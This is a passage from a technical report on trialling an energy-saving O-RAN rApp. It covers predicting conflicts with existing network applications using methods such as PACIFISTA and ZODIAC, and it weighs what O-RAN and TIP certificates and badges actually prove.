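The calculation also assumes that the scenarios are new to the application. If the vendor fixes a failure and the application then passes the same 3,000 scenarios, this shows only that it can handle those scenarios. The operator should withhold some scenarios from the vendor, and restart the count after every change to the program or the model. The trials support a claim only about the conditions they sampled, so even 3,000 trials of ordinary nights would provide no evidence about how the application behaves during a trade fair.

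### On live data, then on live cells

In the next test, the rApp receives real measurements but is not allowed to change anything. Every afternoon it submits a plan, which the platform records but does not carry out. The following morning, staff compare the plan with what happened. If the rApp predicted that a cell would be empty and 200 people used it, that counts as a failure, even though nobody lost service.

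Letting the application observe the network without acting on it is a good way to find broken counters, unusual local habits and differences between the vendor's training data and the operator's network. It takes time, because each night adds only one largely independent trial. After a month with no bad nights, the true rate could still be nearly one in ten. This kind of test also cannot show how the network, including the throughput rApp, would respond to the application's decisions, because those decisions are never carried out.

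For those, the operator needs a small live trial. In *MANATEE*, Montebugnoli, Bonati and colleagues (2026) built a platform that moves an xApp from a simulated base station to an emulated one and then to a real one, with a person approving each move. When a new version replaces an old one, the platform can send the new version 10 percent of the messages, then 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent. If the new version fails a health check at any step, the platform automatically returns to the old one. In tests, these gradual changes produced no errors at up to 600 messages a second.

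An operator would have to adapt this procedure for the energy-saving rApp. The prototype mostly checks the software, such as whether it is running and how fast it replies, but an application can reply promptly while customers' calls are dropping. The trial should therefore also stop if dropped calls rise above their normal range, if a neighbouring cell stays overloaded for 15 minutes, or if any emergency call fails. Because the application sends only one plan a night, the operator can divide the network rather than the messages, starting with three cells whose neighbours cover the same places.

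Returning to the old software version is only part of a rollback. The operator must also withdraw the rApp's permission, wake every cell listed in the operator's own record of changes, and confirm that each one is transmitting. Staff should rehearse and time the full rollback before the trial starts.

An application that works with three cells may still fail with 400. When only three cells sleep, their neighbours are awake and can take their users, but in a citywide plan some of those neighbours may be asleep too. The operator should treat each increase in area as a new trial, and wait for at least one unusually busy night before expanding again.

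## Predicting conflicts with applications already running

The energy-saving rApp can pass every sandbox test alone and still cause trouble when it runs on the same cells as the throughput rApp. Before the live trial, the operator therefore needs to forecast how the new rApp will interact with each application already running.

### Three kinds of conflict

The O-RAN ALLIANCE divides conflicts into direct, indirect and implicit ones.

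| Type | What the applications do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | They set the same parameter | The energy-saving rApp puts a cell to sleep and the throughput rApp wakes it |
| Indirect | They set different parameters with a known shared effect | One application tilts an antenna and another changes a handover setting, and both changes move the boundary between two cells |
| Implicit | They interact through a dependency that nobody knew about in advance | One application moves users into neighbouring cells while another lowers the power of those cells |

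*AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) gives an example of an implicit conflict. A load-balancing xApp detects a crowded cell and changes a handover setting so that neighbouring cells take some of its users. An energy-saving xApp, which has no information about this change, reduces the neighbours' transmission power. The users who moved get a weak signal and more of their handovers fail.

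Sources largely agree on what a direct conflict is, but they word the other two types differently. PACIFISTA, the prediction framework described below, separates them by whether anyone can observe the dependency. *ZODIAC* (Fang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives a narrower example of an implicit conflict, in which each application obeys a limit when it runs alone but the two together exceed it. For instance, two xApps might each keep the total transmission power of three base stations within budget, but exceed it when they run at the same time.

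Under the knowledge-based definition, an implicit conflict becomes an indirect one as soon as an engineer documents it. A vendor's statement that its application has "no indirect conflicts" may therefore mean only that nobody has searched thoroughly for them. The reviewer should ask which parameters and KPIs the vendor examined, and record those instead of the vendor's statement.

The reviewer also needs a complete list of what is already running, because a list taken from a single controller would miss conflicts between xApps and rApps, as well as conflicts between RICs. *COMIX* (2025) distinguishes horizontal conflicts, between xApps, from vertical ones, such as an xApp that contradicts a policy set by an rApp. An xApp can contradict the policy many times before the rApp next updates it. Neighbouring cells may also belong to different near-real-time RICs, and the survey by Wadud and colleagues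 found no O-RAN specification for resolving conflicts between RICs.

### How PACIFISTA compares two applications

Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *PACIFISTA*, predict conflicts from tests in which each application runs alone. The operator first runs an application in a sandbox and logs its commands and the resulting KPIs. It repeats this for each operating condition, such as a given number of phones and traffic load, because two applications may conflict in some conditions but not others. For example, a throughput application may behave much like an energy saver at three in the morning, when traffic is light and it needs few PRBs.

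The application's profile summarizes these logs. For each parameter and KPI, it stores a cumulative distribution F(x), the share of measurements at or below x. If the application allocated 10 PRBs or fewer in 40 percent of the measurements, then F(10) = 0.4. Brach del Prever and colleagues collected at least 3,000 samples per xApp for each type of traffic. For the xApp they checked, a profile built from 3,000 samples was almost the same as one built from more than 60,000.

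PACIFISTA then draws a graph with lines from each application to the parameters it controls, which the developer lists in the manifest, and from each parameter to the KPIs and other parameters it affects. For example, switching off a base station also sets its transmission power to zero. Two applications are in direct conflict if their lines meet at the same parameter. If their lines meet only at a KPI, they influence the same result through different parameters.

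A parameter missing from the manifest can hide a direct conflict, and a missing line in the graph between a parameter and a KPI can hide an indirect one. Engineers can draw these parameter-KPI lines from experience or learn them from data.

The graph shows that two applications could conflict, but not how badly. To estimate that, PACIFISTA compares their distributions, F₁ and F₂, in two ways:

K-S = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

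INT = √( (1/L) ∫ |F₁(x) − F₂(x)| dx )

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance (K-S) is the largest vertical gap between the two curves. The area distance (INT) is based on the area between them, divided by L, the range of values x can take. Both run from 0, for identical distributions, to 1.

Suppose one application always allocates 10 of 50 PRBs and another always allocates 12. Their K-S distance is 1 because their allocations never coincide, and it would still be 1 if the second application always allocated 40. The area distance (INT) is √(2/50) = 0.20 in the first case and √(30/50) ≈ 0.77 in the second. PACIFISTA therefore uses K-S mainly to detect a conflict and INT to measure how severe it is.

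Neither formula works for a setting that has categories instead of numbers, such as whether a cell is awake or asleep. For these settings, PACIFISTA uses a chi-square test and takes 1 minus the p-value as the distance. This is a poor measure of severity because it depends heavily on the amount of data. If one application keeps a cell awake 90 percent of the time and another 88 percent, the distance is about 0.57 with 300 measurements of each and 0.99 with 3,000. Comparing the shares of time directly would be better for the energy-saving rApp, and would give a difference of 2 percentage points in this example.

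PACIFISTA then turns the distances into a severity score for each pair of applications. The operator chooses the KPIs it cares about and how to combine their distances, for example by taking a weighted average or the maximum. The operator also sets a tolerance for the score and ranks the applications by priority. PACIFISTA first accepts every application that conflicts with nothing. It then considers the rest in order of priority, accepting each only if its severity score with every application already accepted is within the tolerance.

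The ranking matters because an application accepted early can keep others out. If an operator ranks its throughput rApp first, the energy-saving rApp may never be accepted, whereas a different order would exclude the throughput rApp instead.

### What happened on Colosseum

Brach del Prever and colleagues tested PACIFISTA on Colosseum with one base station and six phones in a scenario modelled on Rome. The base station divided its 50 PRBs among three slices, which are shares of the network reserved for different kinds of traffic. Five simple xApps set this division. The table compares the broadband slice when the first xApp ran alone and when a second xApp ran beside it.

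| | Second xApp with similar allocations | Second xApp with very different allocations |
|---|---|---|
| Severity score (INT) | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Change in PRBs | −8.6% | −25.9% |
| Change in throughput | −16.4% | −31.8% |

These two pairs produced the paper's main results, a 16 percent loss of throughput for xApps with similar goals and a degradation of up to about 30 percent for opposed ones. The severity score ranked the pairs correctly, but it does not predict the size of the loss. An operator with a seemingly strict tolerance of 0.25 would have accepted the pair that lost 16 percent. With a tolerance of 0.5, it could have run four of the five xApps together.

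In another experiment, an energy-saving and a throughput xApp ran first separately and then together. The throughput xApp alone delivered a median of about 4 megabits per second, and the energy-saving xApp alone used only about 5 of the 50 PRBs. When both ran, the PRB allocation alternated between their target values. Throughput was about 50 percent lower than with the throughput xApp alone, and the network used more PRBs than with the energy-saving xApp alone.

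The swings were also larger when the applications' preferred allocations were further apart. In an eight-minute run, Brach del Prever and colleagues kept one xApp active and changed its partner every two minutes. Three statistical measures of how much the allocation varied all rose as the gap between the two preferred allocations widened.

However, each of the five xApps drew a random allocation around its own fixed average every 250 milliseconds, regardless of the KPIs, so none had a goal in the usual sense. Two of them also stood in for the energy-saving and throughput xApps. The swings therefore came from two programs overwriting each other's allocations, and the experiment does not show what happens when applications respond to each other's effects. The paper also doesn't explain why the same pair of xApps reduced throughput by about 50 percent in one experiment and 32 percent in the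 other, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain.

The same conflict can help one group of customers and hurt another. In the slice for urgent, low-volume traffic, the pair with similar allocations gave users 51 percent more PRBs than the first xApp alone and left 84 percent less data waiting to be sent. PACIFISTA measures conflict as a distance, which has no sign, so it would count a large improvement as a conflict as well as a large loss. The operator should check whether each change is an improvement before rejecting a pair.

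It should also check the scores for consistency. The published table gives a severity of zero between the fourth and fifth xApps, which would mean they affected throughput and waiting data in the same way. That cannot be right, because their scores against the first xApp differ, at 0.33 and 0.59. An operator relying on the table would have accepted the pair without further testing.

All of this took place in a single cell. A profile of the energy-saving rApp would also have to include the KPIs of the neighbouring cells.

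### Predicting performance from how often each application acts

PACIFISTA scores applications without considering whether they act ten times a second or every few minutes. In *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN* (March 2026), Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues use the same profiles as PACIFISTA to predict the network's actual performance, and they account for how often each application acts.

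Their method relies on the fact that a parameter keeps the value of the latest command. If two applications set the same parameter, the one that acts more often will usually have acted last. Each application i therefore gets a weight based on its period τᵢ, the time between its commands:

wᵢ = (1/τᵢ) / Σⱼ(1/τⱼ)

The predicted distribution is the weighted average of the individual ones:

F(x) = Σᵢ wᵢFᵢ(x)

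Suppose the throughput application is an xApp that sets a cell's PRB allocation every 0.1 seconds, and the energy-saving application is an rApp that sets it every 5 seconds. They issue 1/0.1 = 10 and 1/5 = 0.2 commands per second, for a total of 10.2. The throughput application gets a weight of 10/10.2 ≈ 0.98, and the energy-saving application gets 0.2/10.2 ≈ 0.02. The network would behave almost as if the energy-saving application were not there, and the operator would be paying for software that saves almost no energy.

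A direct count gives a similar answer. The energy-saving application sends one command every 5 seconds, and the throughput application overwrites it within 0.1 seconds. The energy-saving commands are therefore in force at most 2 percent of the time, or about 1 percent on average if they arrive at random moments between the throughput application's commands.

The exact moment at which each application acts matters most when both have the same period. If both act once a second and one always acts just after the other, the later one controls the parameter almost all the time, although the formula gives each a weight of 0.5. Brach del Prever and colleagues suggest correcting the periods to reflect how long each command stays in force, for example 0.8 and 0.2 seconds. But putting these numbers into the formula as printed gives weights of 0.2 and 0.8, which are reversed. The operator can instead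 use each command's share of the time directly as the correct weight.

The researchers tested the method on Colosseum with one base station, three phones and two new xApps. One xApp saved energy by reducing the PRBs allocated to each slice, and the other raised throughput by increasing them, both three PRBs at a time. The table gives the K-S distance between the predicted and measured distributions for the broadband slice, where 0 would be a perfect prediction.

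| Period of energy-saving xApp | Period of throughput xApp | PRBs | Throughput | Data waiting to be sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 1 s | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 2 s | 10 s | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 10 s | 2 s | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.28 |

None of the area distances in the 2026 paper is above 0.12, but they can't be compared directly with PACIFISTA's because the 2026 paper defines this distance without the square root. An area distance of 0.12 would be about 0.35 on PACIFISTA's scale, so an operator can't apply a tolerance set on one scale to the other.

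The throughput predictions were also an easy test. When the two xApps ran separately, their throughput distributions were only 0.34 apart on the K-S scale, so any reasonable mixture of the two would have been close to the measurements. PRB allocation was a harder test because the separate distributions were 0.99 apart, and the method was much less accurate there. The results cover only two xApps and three combinations of periods. They are encouraging evidence that the method can give a rough forecast, but they would not justify skipping a joint test for an application in the full tier.

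### When applications react to each other

Both methods assume that an application behaves the same way whether or not the other one is running. PACIFISTA's five random xApps ignored the network, so they met this assumption automatically. Their results therefore cannot show whether it holds for real applications.

The least accurate prediction in the 2026 study came when the energy-saving xApp acted five times as often as the competing application. The formula gave the xApp a weight of 0.83 and predicted mostly low PRB allocations, but these were rare in practice. The xApp was designed to leave enough capacity for users' requests and could change allocations only in small steps, so its commands depended on what the network was already doing. Brach del Prever and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may fall when applications influence each other strongly.

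The assumption could fail much more badly for the running example. The energy-saving rApp sends one plan a day. If the throughput rApp set the state of every cell once a minute, the formula would give the energy-saving rApp a weight of less than 0.001 and predict that it saves almost nothing. But if the throughput rApp wakes a cell only when customers' speeds drop, no fixed weight would be right for every night. On a quiet night, speeds never drop, so the cell sleeps until morning and the energy-saving rApp achieves everything its vendor promised. On the night of a trade fair, the throughput rApp may wake the cell within minutes.

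Applications that react can even settle down peacefully. Zolghadr, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Conflict and Compatibility Conditions for Agents in AI-RAN*, model applications that act only when a KPI leaves an acceptable range, defined by a target r and a tolerance δ on either side. Two applications that monitor the same KPI are compatible if their ranges overlap:

|r₁ − r₂| ≤ δ₁ + δ₂

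Suppose the throughput application accepts 30 megabits per second plus or minus 5, and the energy-saving application accepts 22 plus or minus 4. The targets are 8 apart and the tolerances add up to 9, so the ranges overlap between 25 and 26. If throughput stays in that overlap, neither application sends a command, even though both control the same parameter, which O-RAN defines as a direct conflict.

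Zolghadr and colleagues simulated such a pair in one fourth-generation cell, with tolerances of 10 megabits per second. When the targets were no more than 17 megabits per second apart, the applications shared control of the PRBs, and throughput fell outside their ranges by less than 0.2 percent on average. At separations of 18 to 20, the ranges still overlapped, but the base station offered only six possible PRB allocations, and none produced a throughput inside the narrow overlap. The average violation rose to about 5.8 percent. Above 20, the ranges no longer overlapped, so the researchers gave the energy-saving application priority. At a separation of 25, the average violation reached about 26 percent.

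Whether applications meet their targets also depends on traffic. In another simulation, the applications' ranges overlapped between 37 and 52 megabits per second, but with 30 phones or fewer, customers did not request enough data to reach 37, so the applications missed their targets even though they were compatible. The test is therefore an easy way to identify pairs that can never satisfy both objectives, but the operator still has to check whether the other pairs can do so on its own cells.

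A learned application may not have a fixed range. *Agentic AI-RAN* (2026) points out that formal guarantees of stability are hard to obtain when several controllers adapt to one another's actions.

Fang and colleagues prove that collecting more data from separate runs does not solve this problem. They split the next state of the network into its normal development, the effect of application A, the effect of application B, and a joint effect that exists only when both applications depart from their default behaviour. The joint effect is zero in any run where only one application is active, so data from such runs would look the same whether the joint effect was harmless or disastrous when both are active.

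For example, suppose the energy-saving rApp puts a cell to sleep while another application lowers the power of the cell next door. When only one application runs, the cell it hasn't changed still covers the area at full strength. When both run, a street between the two cells may lose coverage, and neither application's profile shows this.

ZODIAC, a system built by Fang and colleagues, uses separate runs to learn a model of each xApp and of the network. It then searches for starting conditions and user movements that seem likely to cause a conflict, avoiding conditions where the models' predictions are uncertain. An operator can reproduce the suggested conditions in a simulator with both xApps running.

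In a simple simulation with three base stations and five phones, 91 percent of ZODIAC's top 20 suggestions for direct conflicts were real, as were 82.5 percent for indirect conflicts and 78 percent for implicit ones, compared with 7.5 to 12 percent for a random search. A simpler search using the same kind of learned models came within 5 to 7 percentage points of ZODIAC, so most of the benefit seems to come from using such models to search. In a more realistic simulator, where the researchers tested only a direct conflict, 75 percent of the top 20 were real. These results make ZODIAC a good way to choose joint tests, but if it finds no conflict, that is weak evidence that none exists.

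The operator can also check, with little extra testing, whether the separate profiles are usable. PACIFISTA's test conditions specify the values of parameters that an application does not control, so the operator can profile the throughput rApp once with all cells awake and once with a typical night plan already in force, without running the energy-saving rApp. If the throughput rApp sends much the same commands in both cases, the weighted prediction is a reasonable first estimate. If it responds to the sleeping cells by raising power or waking them, the operator should ignore the prediction and run both applications together.

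### Teaching a model to recognise conflicts

Some researchers train a model to classify conflicts so that engineers wouldn't have to write rules for every combination of application, parameter and KPI. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz generated artificial records for networks with 5 to 50 xApps, each covering a million time steps, and trained three classifiers to label each record as a direct, indirect or implicit conflict, or as no conflict.

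One was a graph neural network, which learns from the connections between applications, parameters and KPIs. With 10 xApps and a medium level of conflict, it classified 97 percent of the records correctly, but a program that always answered "no conflict" would have scored at least 93 percent, because only 5 to 7 percent of the records contained a conflict. The network's macro-F1 score, which gives rare classes the same weight as common ones, was only 67 percent. Adding artificial examples of the rare classes to the training data raised it to 99.8 percent. An operator assessing such a product should ask for a separate score for each type of conflict.

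Even a score of 99.8 percent is little evidence of how the classifiers would perform on real networks. The labels came from a set of hand-written rules, which scored 100 percent by definition, so the classifiers learned to imitate those rules and cannot have learned to find conflicts that the rules miss. This is a particular problem for implicit conflicts, because a rule can label a hidden dependency only if the person who wrote it already knew about the dependency. In the artificial data, an implicit conflict was a harmful change to a parameter that the researchers had deliberately assigned to no xApp.

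In a simulation of 13 cells in central Dublin, the classifiers took about 0.12 milliseconds per decision and the rules took 0.41. Both are far below the near-real-time RIC's minimum of 10 milliseconds, so speed alone would not justify switching from rules to classifiers in a network of that size. The simulation contained only direct conflicts, which a reviewer can usually find by comparing two manifests.

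The underlying problem is a shortage of labelled data. Wadud and colleagues surveyed 106 papers and found no shared benchmark for any of the three types of conflict. Reliable labels are hard to obtain because a change in traffic or radio conditions can affect the KPIs in the same way as a conflict. If speeds fall at ten in the evening, the energy-saving rApp may have put one cell too many to sleep, or a concert may have ended. Operators have plenty of measurements but few records of which explanation was correct. Armstrong and colleagues, whose work the survey describes, used historical data from about 800 live cells to predict the effects of configuration changes, but they did not test how well they could detect conflicts.

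An operator can create better labels in its own sandbox by replaying the same traffic with the energy-saving rApp alone, the throughput rApp alone, both, and neither. If running both reduces speed by more than the sum of the two separate losses, the excess is the joint effect that separate profiles cannot reveal. Repeating this on many nights of recorded traffic would produce labels based on measured harm. The process is slow, and the labels would be valid only for that pair of applications, but a classifier trained on them would at least learn from real interactions.

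Until such data exists, learned models are more useful for suggesting which parameters affect which KPIs than for predicting whether applications will conflict. The survey describes several models that estimate these connections. An engineer can test each suggested connection and add the confirmed ones to PACIFISTA's graph.

### Why nobody can test every combination

If separate profiles can miss a joint effect, the obvious alternative is to run the applications together in every combination. This quickly becomes impossible. An operator with 12 applications has

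12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs

and the number of groups of two or more is

2¹² − 12 − 1 = 4,083

Twelve applications can form 66 pairs, or 4,083 groups of two or more. If each joint test took three days, testing the pairs would take 198 days and testing the groups more than 33 years. Testing each group under five operating conditions would take five times as long. Updating one application, for example by retraining its model, would mean repeating the tests for the 11 pairs or 2,047 groups that include it. PACIFISTA instead needs only 12 profiles for each operating condition, and an update requires new profiles only for the application that changed. Its prototype produces a conflict report in about 20 seconds.

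Zolghadr and colleagues prove that testing only pairs of applications is sufficient in one situation. If every application has a fixed acceptable range for each KPI, and every pair of ranges for a given KPI overlaps, then all the ranges for that KPI share at least one value. But this guarantees only that a state acceptable to every application exists in theory, and the applications may never bring the network to it.

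For instance, suppose a cell has room for 25 more users, and three applications each move 10 users into it for different reasons. Any two of them add 20 users, which the cell can handle, but all three add 30 and overload it. Each of the 66 pairs could therefore pass its test even though the network fails when all three applications run together.

The operator does not need to test groups of applications that it will never run. If it intends to run all 12, the most important test is of all 12 together. It should then repeat that test with each application missing in turn, because any of them may crash or be withdrawn, and the others may depend on it. These 13 joint tests would take 39 days at three days each. The operator can use the severity scores to choose a few pairs for closer study, and a search like ZODIAC's to choose the test conditions. This plan would miss a conflict that appears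 only when two particular applications are absent, but such cases are less common, and the operator can test for them before any planned withdrawal.

The energy-saving and throughput rApps belong on the list of pairs whatever their scores, because both may control the state of the same cells. The operator should rerun its sandbox scenarios with both active and record how often each reverses the other's commands. If the throughput rApp wakes the business park's cell every ordinary night, the operator can ask the vendors to adjust their targets, keep the two applications on separate cells, or reject the new application.

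Some conflicts will still get through. *Conflict Mitigation Framework and Conflict Detection in O-RAN Near-RT RIC* (2023) concludes that the dependencies between control decisions are too complex for a fixed configuration to prevent every conflict, so the rest must be detected and arbitrated while the network is running.

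## What certificates and badges prove

The vendor of the energy-saving rApp may offer a certificate and ask the operator to skip some of its own tests. A certificate usually covers less than the word "certified" suggests, so before agreeing, the operator needs to know what the laboratory tested, on which software version, and who set the requirements.

### The three O-RAN awards

The O-RAN ALLIANCE's *O-RAN Certification and Badging Program* offers one certificate and two kinds of badge.

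| Award | What the laboratory tests | Who receives it | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate | One product against the specification, on one or more named interfaces | That product | Its other interfaces, and whether it works with any particular partner |
| Interoperability badge | Two products connected through a named interface | Both products | Whether either works with a third company's product |
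| End-to-end badge | A whole system or subsystem, against minimum requirements for functions and security | Every product in the system | What happens if the operator replaces one of the products |

Rakuten Symphony, which makes radio network software, has a certificate and both types of badge. In January 2026 it announced a certificate for its distributed unit, covering the link to the radio unit, and an interoperability badge for the same unit paired with an NEC radio unit (Rakuten Symphony, 2026). It had received an end-to-end badge two years earlier. An operator connecting this distributed unit to a radio unit from a company other than NEC can still use the certificate as evidence, but the interoperability badge does not apply.

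End-to-end tests treat the system as a black box and examine its output. In November 2025, the Singapore test centre gave G REIGNS and WNC an end-to-end badge based on the O-RAN ALLIANCE's end-to-end and security tests, according to FCP's *O-RAN Global PlugFest Fall 2025* (2026). The badge's requirements concern functions and security, though it can also indicate performance.

Only an Open Testing and Integration Centre (OTIC) can award these certificates and badges, and only to member companies of the O-RAN ALLIANCE, so an independent developer would have to join first. The ALLIANCE's *Overview of Open Testing and Integration Centre (OTIC)* (2023) reported 11 centres in April 2023. Digital Catapult, a British innovation centre, later qualified as an OTIC, joining 20 others, according to Computer Weekly.

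Each centre chooses its own services. The O-RAN ALLIANCE's *Open Testing & Integration Centres (OTIC)* page lists which of the three awards each one may give. Centres also host demonstrations and "PlugFests", events where vendors try out their products together, so a vendor can truthfully claim that an OTIC tested its product even if the product never earned an award.

### Can a RIC or an application earn one?

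The 2023 rules limited awards to network functions with O-RAN interfaces. The near-real-time RIC was eligible in principle, but the ALLIANCE had defined certificates and badges only for parts of the base station. None were available for RICs until late 2025, when version 12 of the certification procedures introduced awards for A1, according to the O-RAN ALLIANCE's *76 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since July 2025*. An A1 certificate is evidence that a RIC exchanges policies in the correct format, but not that the policies make sense.

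The ALLIANCE's summaries of version 12 and version 13 (February 2026) do not mention an award for an rApp or xApp. However, since late 2025 the R1 test specification has included conformance tests of the rApp itself, which could support such an award. They cover how the rApp connects to the platform at start-up, offers data, registers and finds machine-learning models, and manages configuration. An award based on these tests would cover roughly the same functions as the first test in the operator's sandbox.

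The ALLIANCE lists every award in a public catalogue, along with its company and product. In April 2024 the catalogue held 23 products from 16 companies, and five centres had made all the awards (O-RAN ALLIANCE, 2024). That total predates the A1 awards, so it doesn't show whether a RIC has earned one since. Later announcements mostly concern base station products. In September 2025, for example, Radisys received an end-to-end badge for its 5G RAN software (Saseendran, 2025, *Radisys Awarded Prestigious O-RAN End-to-End Badge for 5G RAN Software*).

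An operator that hears of an "O-RAN certified" application should look for that exact product in the catalogue. The vendor may mean that the underlying platform has a certificate, or that the vendor itself believes the application follows the specifications.

### Who can read the test reports

A summary report, a test report and detailed measurements, such as logs and captured network traffic, support each award. The centre must give the two reports to any operator that belongs to the ALLIANCE and asks for them. Everyone else, including regulators and operators outside the ALLIANCE, needs the consent of the centre and of every vendor that took part to get them.

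The duty to share does not explicitly cover the detailed measurements, which are often the most useful part. An operator could use them to see how close a product came to failing, or whether it passed only after several attempts. The purchase contract should require the vendor to supply them.

### A badge for an rApp

The Telecom Infra Project (TIP), an industry group of operators and vendors, has a separate badge scheme that does cover RIC applications. Deutsche Telekom announced a TIP silver badge for an rApp from AirHop Communications. The badge was the first for what the operator called an essential RIC use case tested with several vendors' products.

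The use case was assigning physical cell identifiers. Every 5G cell broadcasts one of 1,008 numbers, which phones use to distinguish it from its neighbours. A large network has more cells than available numbers, so it has to reuse numbers. If neighbouring cells share a number, phones can confuse them and handovers may fail. An rApp for this job looks for such clashes and assigns new numbers.

The test took place at i14y Lab in Germany. AirHop's rApp ran on Juniper's RIC, and Keysight provided the simulated network. TIP defined the test scenarios and Deutsche Telekom supplied the requirements.

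This badge is better evidence about an application than any of O-RAN's awards, because the rApp had to do its job on another company's platform and a customer decided what counted as success. Its main limitation is that the job was relatively easy to simulate. A simulator can count clashing identifiers exactly if it has the right list of neighbouring cells. It also has to model traffic, radio signals and where people go to show whether a sleeping cell would leave customers without service. A similar badge for the energy-saving rApp would therefore depend much more on how good the simulation is.

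The announcement gives no measurements, such as how many clashes the rApp removed. According to the announcement, AirHop, Juniper and Keysight contributed to TIP's use cases. Their experience probably made the tests more realistic, but these companies also benefit from the tests they helped to shape. Deutsche Telekom's requirements provide some protection against tests that are too easy.

TIP was also validating a second use case, keeping a network slice at its promised level of service. This use case is closer to the conflicts in the illustrative case, because an application that protects one slice may take capacity from another.

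### What operators and platform vendors ask for as well

Deutsche Telekom expects badges to help it choose vendors and to reduce the work of integration and acceptance testing, but it still plans to do that work. In its 2023 paper, the O-RAN ALLIANCE also warns operators not to use an award as a substitute for their own tests before deployment.

NTIA's *IORS 2024 Interactive Discussion Notes* (2024), from a session organised by a US government agency, raise the possibility of two sets of tests. Laboratories around the world would share the first, and each operator would add a second for its own requirements. This would suit the energy-saving rApp. A laboratory could check the rApp's R1 messages and its response to missing traffic counts, and the operator would test it on the business park and the other places where a mistake would matter most. In its principles, GCOT asks operators to publish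 their requirements where possible, which would let developers prepare for the second set before they apply.

An operator without a good sandbox can also commission a test. ARA-OTIC, a centre at Iowa State University, offers tests of use cases that involve a RIC and has equipment to emulate 2,048 phones. The operator would get a report on its own requirements even if the test did not lead to an O-RAN award.

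Platform vendors have their own certification programmes. Ericsson's *Open RAN is secure and ready for deployment* describes the company's rApp Certification Service for outside developers as part of its support for a third-party ecosystem. A platform vendor knows where its software departs from the specification or leaves something undefined, so its engineers may find faults that a general R1 test would miss.

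Because Ericsson's own rApps compete with those it certifies, an operator should ask for published criteria, a time limit for each decision and a right of appeal to someone outside the company. Ericsson's certification also covers only its own platform, so an operator that buys an Ericsson-certified rApp for a Nokia platform should ask who repeated the tests there.

### Riggio's case for mandatory certification

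Riggio proposes compulsory certification. An rApp that can write A1 policies would go through static code analysis, a scan of its components and a period of observation in an isolated sandbox. Other rApps would go through lighter checks. Those that passed would receive a mark, which operators would require before onboarding them.

The main drawback of certification is the time it takes. Developers would have more compliance work before each release, and operators would wait longer for new versions. If a vendor published a version every month and certification took six weeks, each version would be out of date by the time it was certified. Riggio also proposes a monitored probation before an rApp gets full authority, which would add to the delay.

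Certification delays can make a network less secure by holding up updates that fix dangerous flaws. A compulsory scheme would therefore need a faster route for security fixes, limited to those that don't change the application's decisions or permissions.

Riggio compares his proposal with the GSMA's Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme (NESAS). Under NESAS, auditors examine how a vendor develops and maintains its products, and an accredited laboratory tests a particular product against security requirements for that type of equipment.

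| | NESAS | Riggio's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Network equipment | rApps |
| Vendor's development process | Independent auditors examine it | Not among the listed tests |
| Product | Security tests written for its type | Code analysis, component scan and sandbox observation |
| Depth | Depends on the type of equipment | Depends on whether the rApp can write A1 policies |
| Obligation | Voluntary, though a customer can require it | Compulsory before onboarding |

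The audit is the part of NESAS most worth copying. It covers the process that produces every version of a product, so when the software changes every month, its results last longer than those of a test on one version. The product tests are harder to copy because rApps vary more than equipment of one type. Radio units do much the same job everywhere, so a standards body can write one list of tests for them, but rApps do anything from charting traffic to switching off cells.

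Neither scheme would show whether the energy-saving rApp chooses the right cells. Riggio's sandbox stage is meant to find security problems, so a non-malicious application with a poor algorithm could pass it.

The O-RAN ALLIANCE (2026) reports that it has established a Security Assurance Program with the GSMA's NESAS, using O-RAN's own test specifications. It had planned to introduce the programme in version 13 of its certification procedures but postponed it to the next release. In July 2026 it published a security assurance scheme for the radio unit, with requirements and test cases. Riggio's proposal would need a similar scheme for rApps.

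He expects that to take several years, partly because each specification takes six to twelve months to revise. The ALLIANCE has recently been quicker, since its security requirements went through three versions between late 2025 and July 2026. His overall estimate is still plausible, because the ALLIANCE counted the near-real-time RIC as eligible for awards in April 2023 and took about two and a half years to define an award for A1.

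### Testing once and deploying many times

The ALLIANCE promotes its programme to vendors with the phrase "test once and deploy many". This could save developers a lot of work. If 30 operators each spend two weeks on the same interface tests, the developer has to support 60 weeks of nearly identical testing.

Some evidence suggests that integration is getting faster. In *Open RAN's AI era puts interoperability and testing in focus* (Tomás, 2026), Mark Reudink of the research organisation Battelle says the time needed to integrate active antenna units has fallen from months to weeks. He credits more mature vendor software as well as better testing platforms, so certification may account for little of the improvement. Antenna units are also much easier to integrate than applications because they do the same job at every site.

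For an application, some results apply almost anywhere and others hardly at all:

| Result | Does it apply on another network? |
|---|---|
| The package has no known flaws | Yes, until someone finds a new one |
| Messages over R1 follow the specification | Yes, if the platform uses the same versions |
| Missing data does not lead to bad commands | Mostly, but platforms may report gaps differently |
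| The application saves a certain share of energy | No, because it depends on traffic and on the existing rules |
| Customers keep coverage while cells sleep | No, because it depends on the buildings and the neighbouring cells |
| It works alongside other applications | Only with the same applications, settings and conditions |

An application that performs well in one setting can perform badly in another, as Yu and colleagues found when they moved a fault detector to a new layout. A laboratory also could not certify an application against every combination of others that might run alongside it, because there are far too many.

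A laboratory could publish a PACIFISTA-style profile of the application under standard conditions, which would be more useful to operators than a pass. An operator could compare this profile with those of its own applications to decide which pairs to test first, though it would still need to run the joint tests. Laboratories would also need a common measurement format, which the O-RAN programme lacked in 2023.

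Operators can share results only if laboratories agree. The NTIA notes call for common pass/fail criteria and automated tests that many laboratories could run, but warn that using the same test scripts everywhere would involve significant overhead. Version 13 of the O-RAN procedures added definitions of repeatability and reproducibility. In ordinary usage, a result is repeatable if the same laboratory gets it again and reproducible if a different laboratory does. A good next step would be to send one application to several laboratories and publish how much their results differ.

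Shared certification can also spread a laboratory's mistakes, because if the laboratory overlooks a backdoor, every operator that relied on its certificate may admit the same application. Riggio adds that an rApp running at many operators could collect data from all of them without any single operator seeing how much it had gathered. An operator might reasonably let an rApp send hourly traffic totals from its own network to the vendor's cloud. But the same totals from every network in a country would reveal much more, and a certificate based on one installation would not address this.

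### When a certificate should lapse

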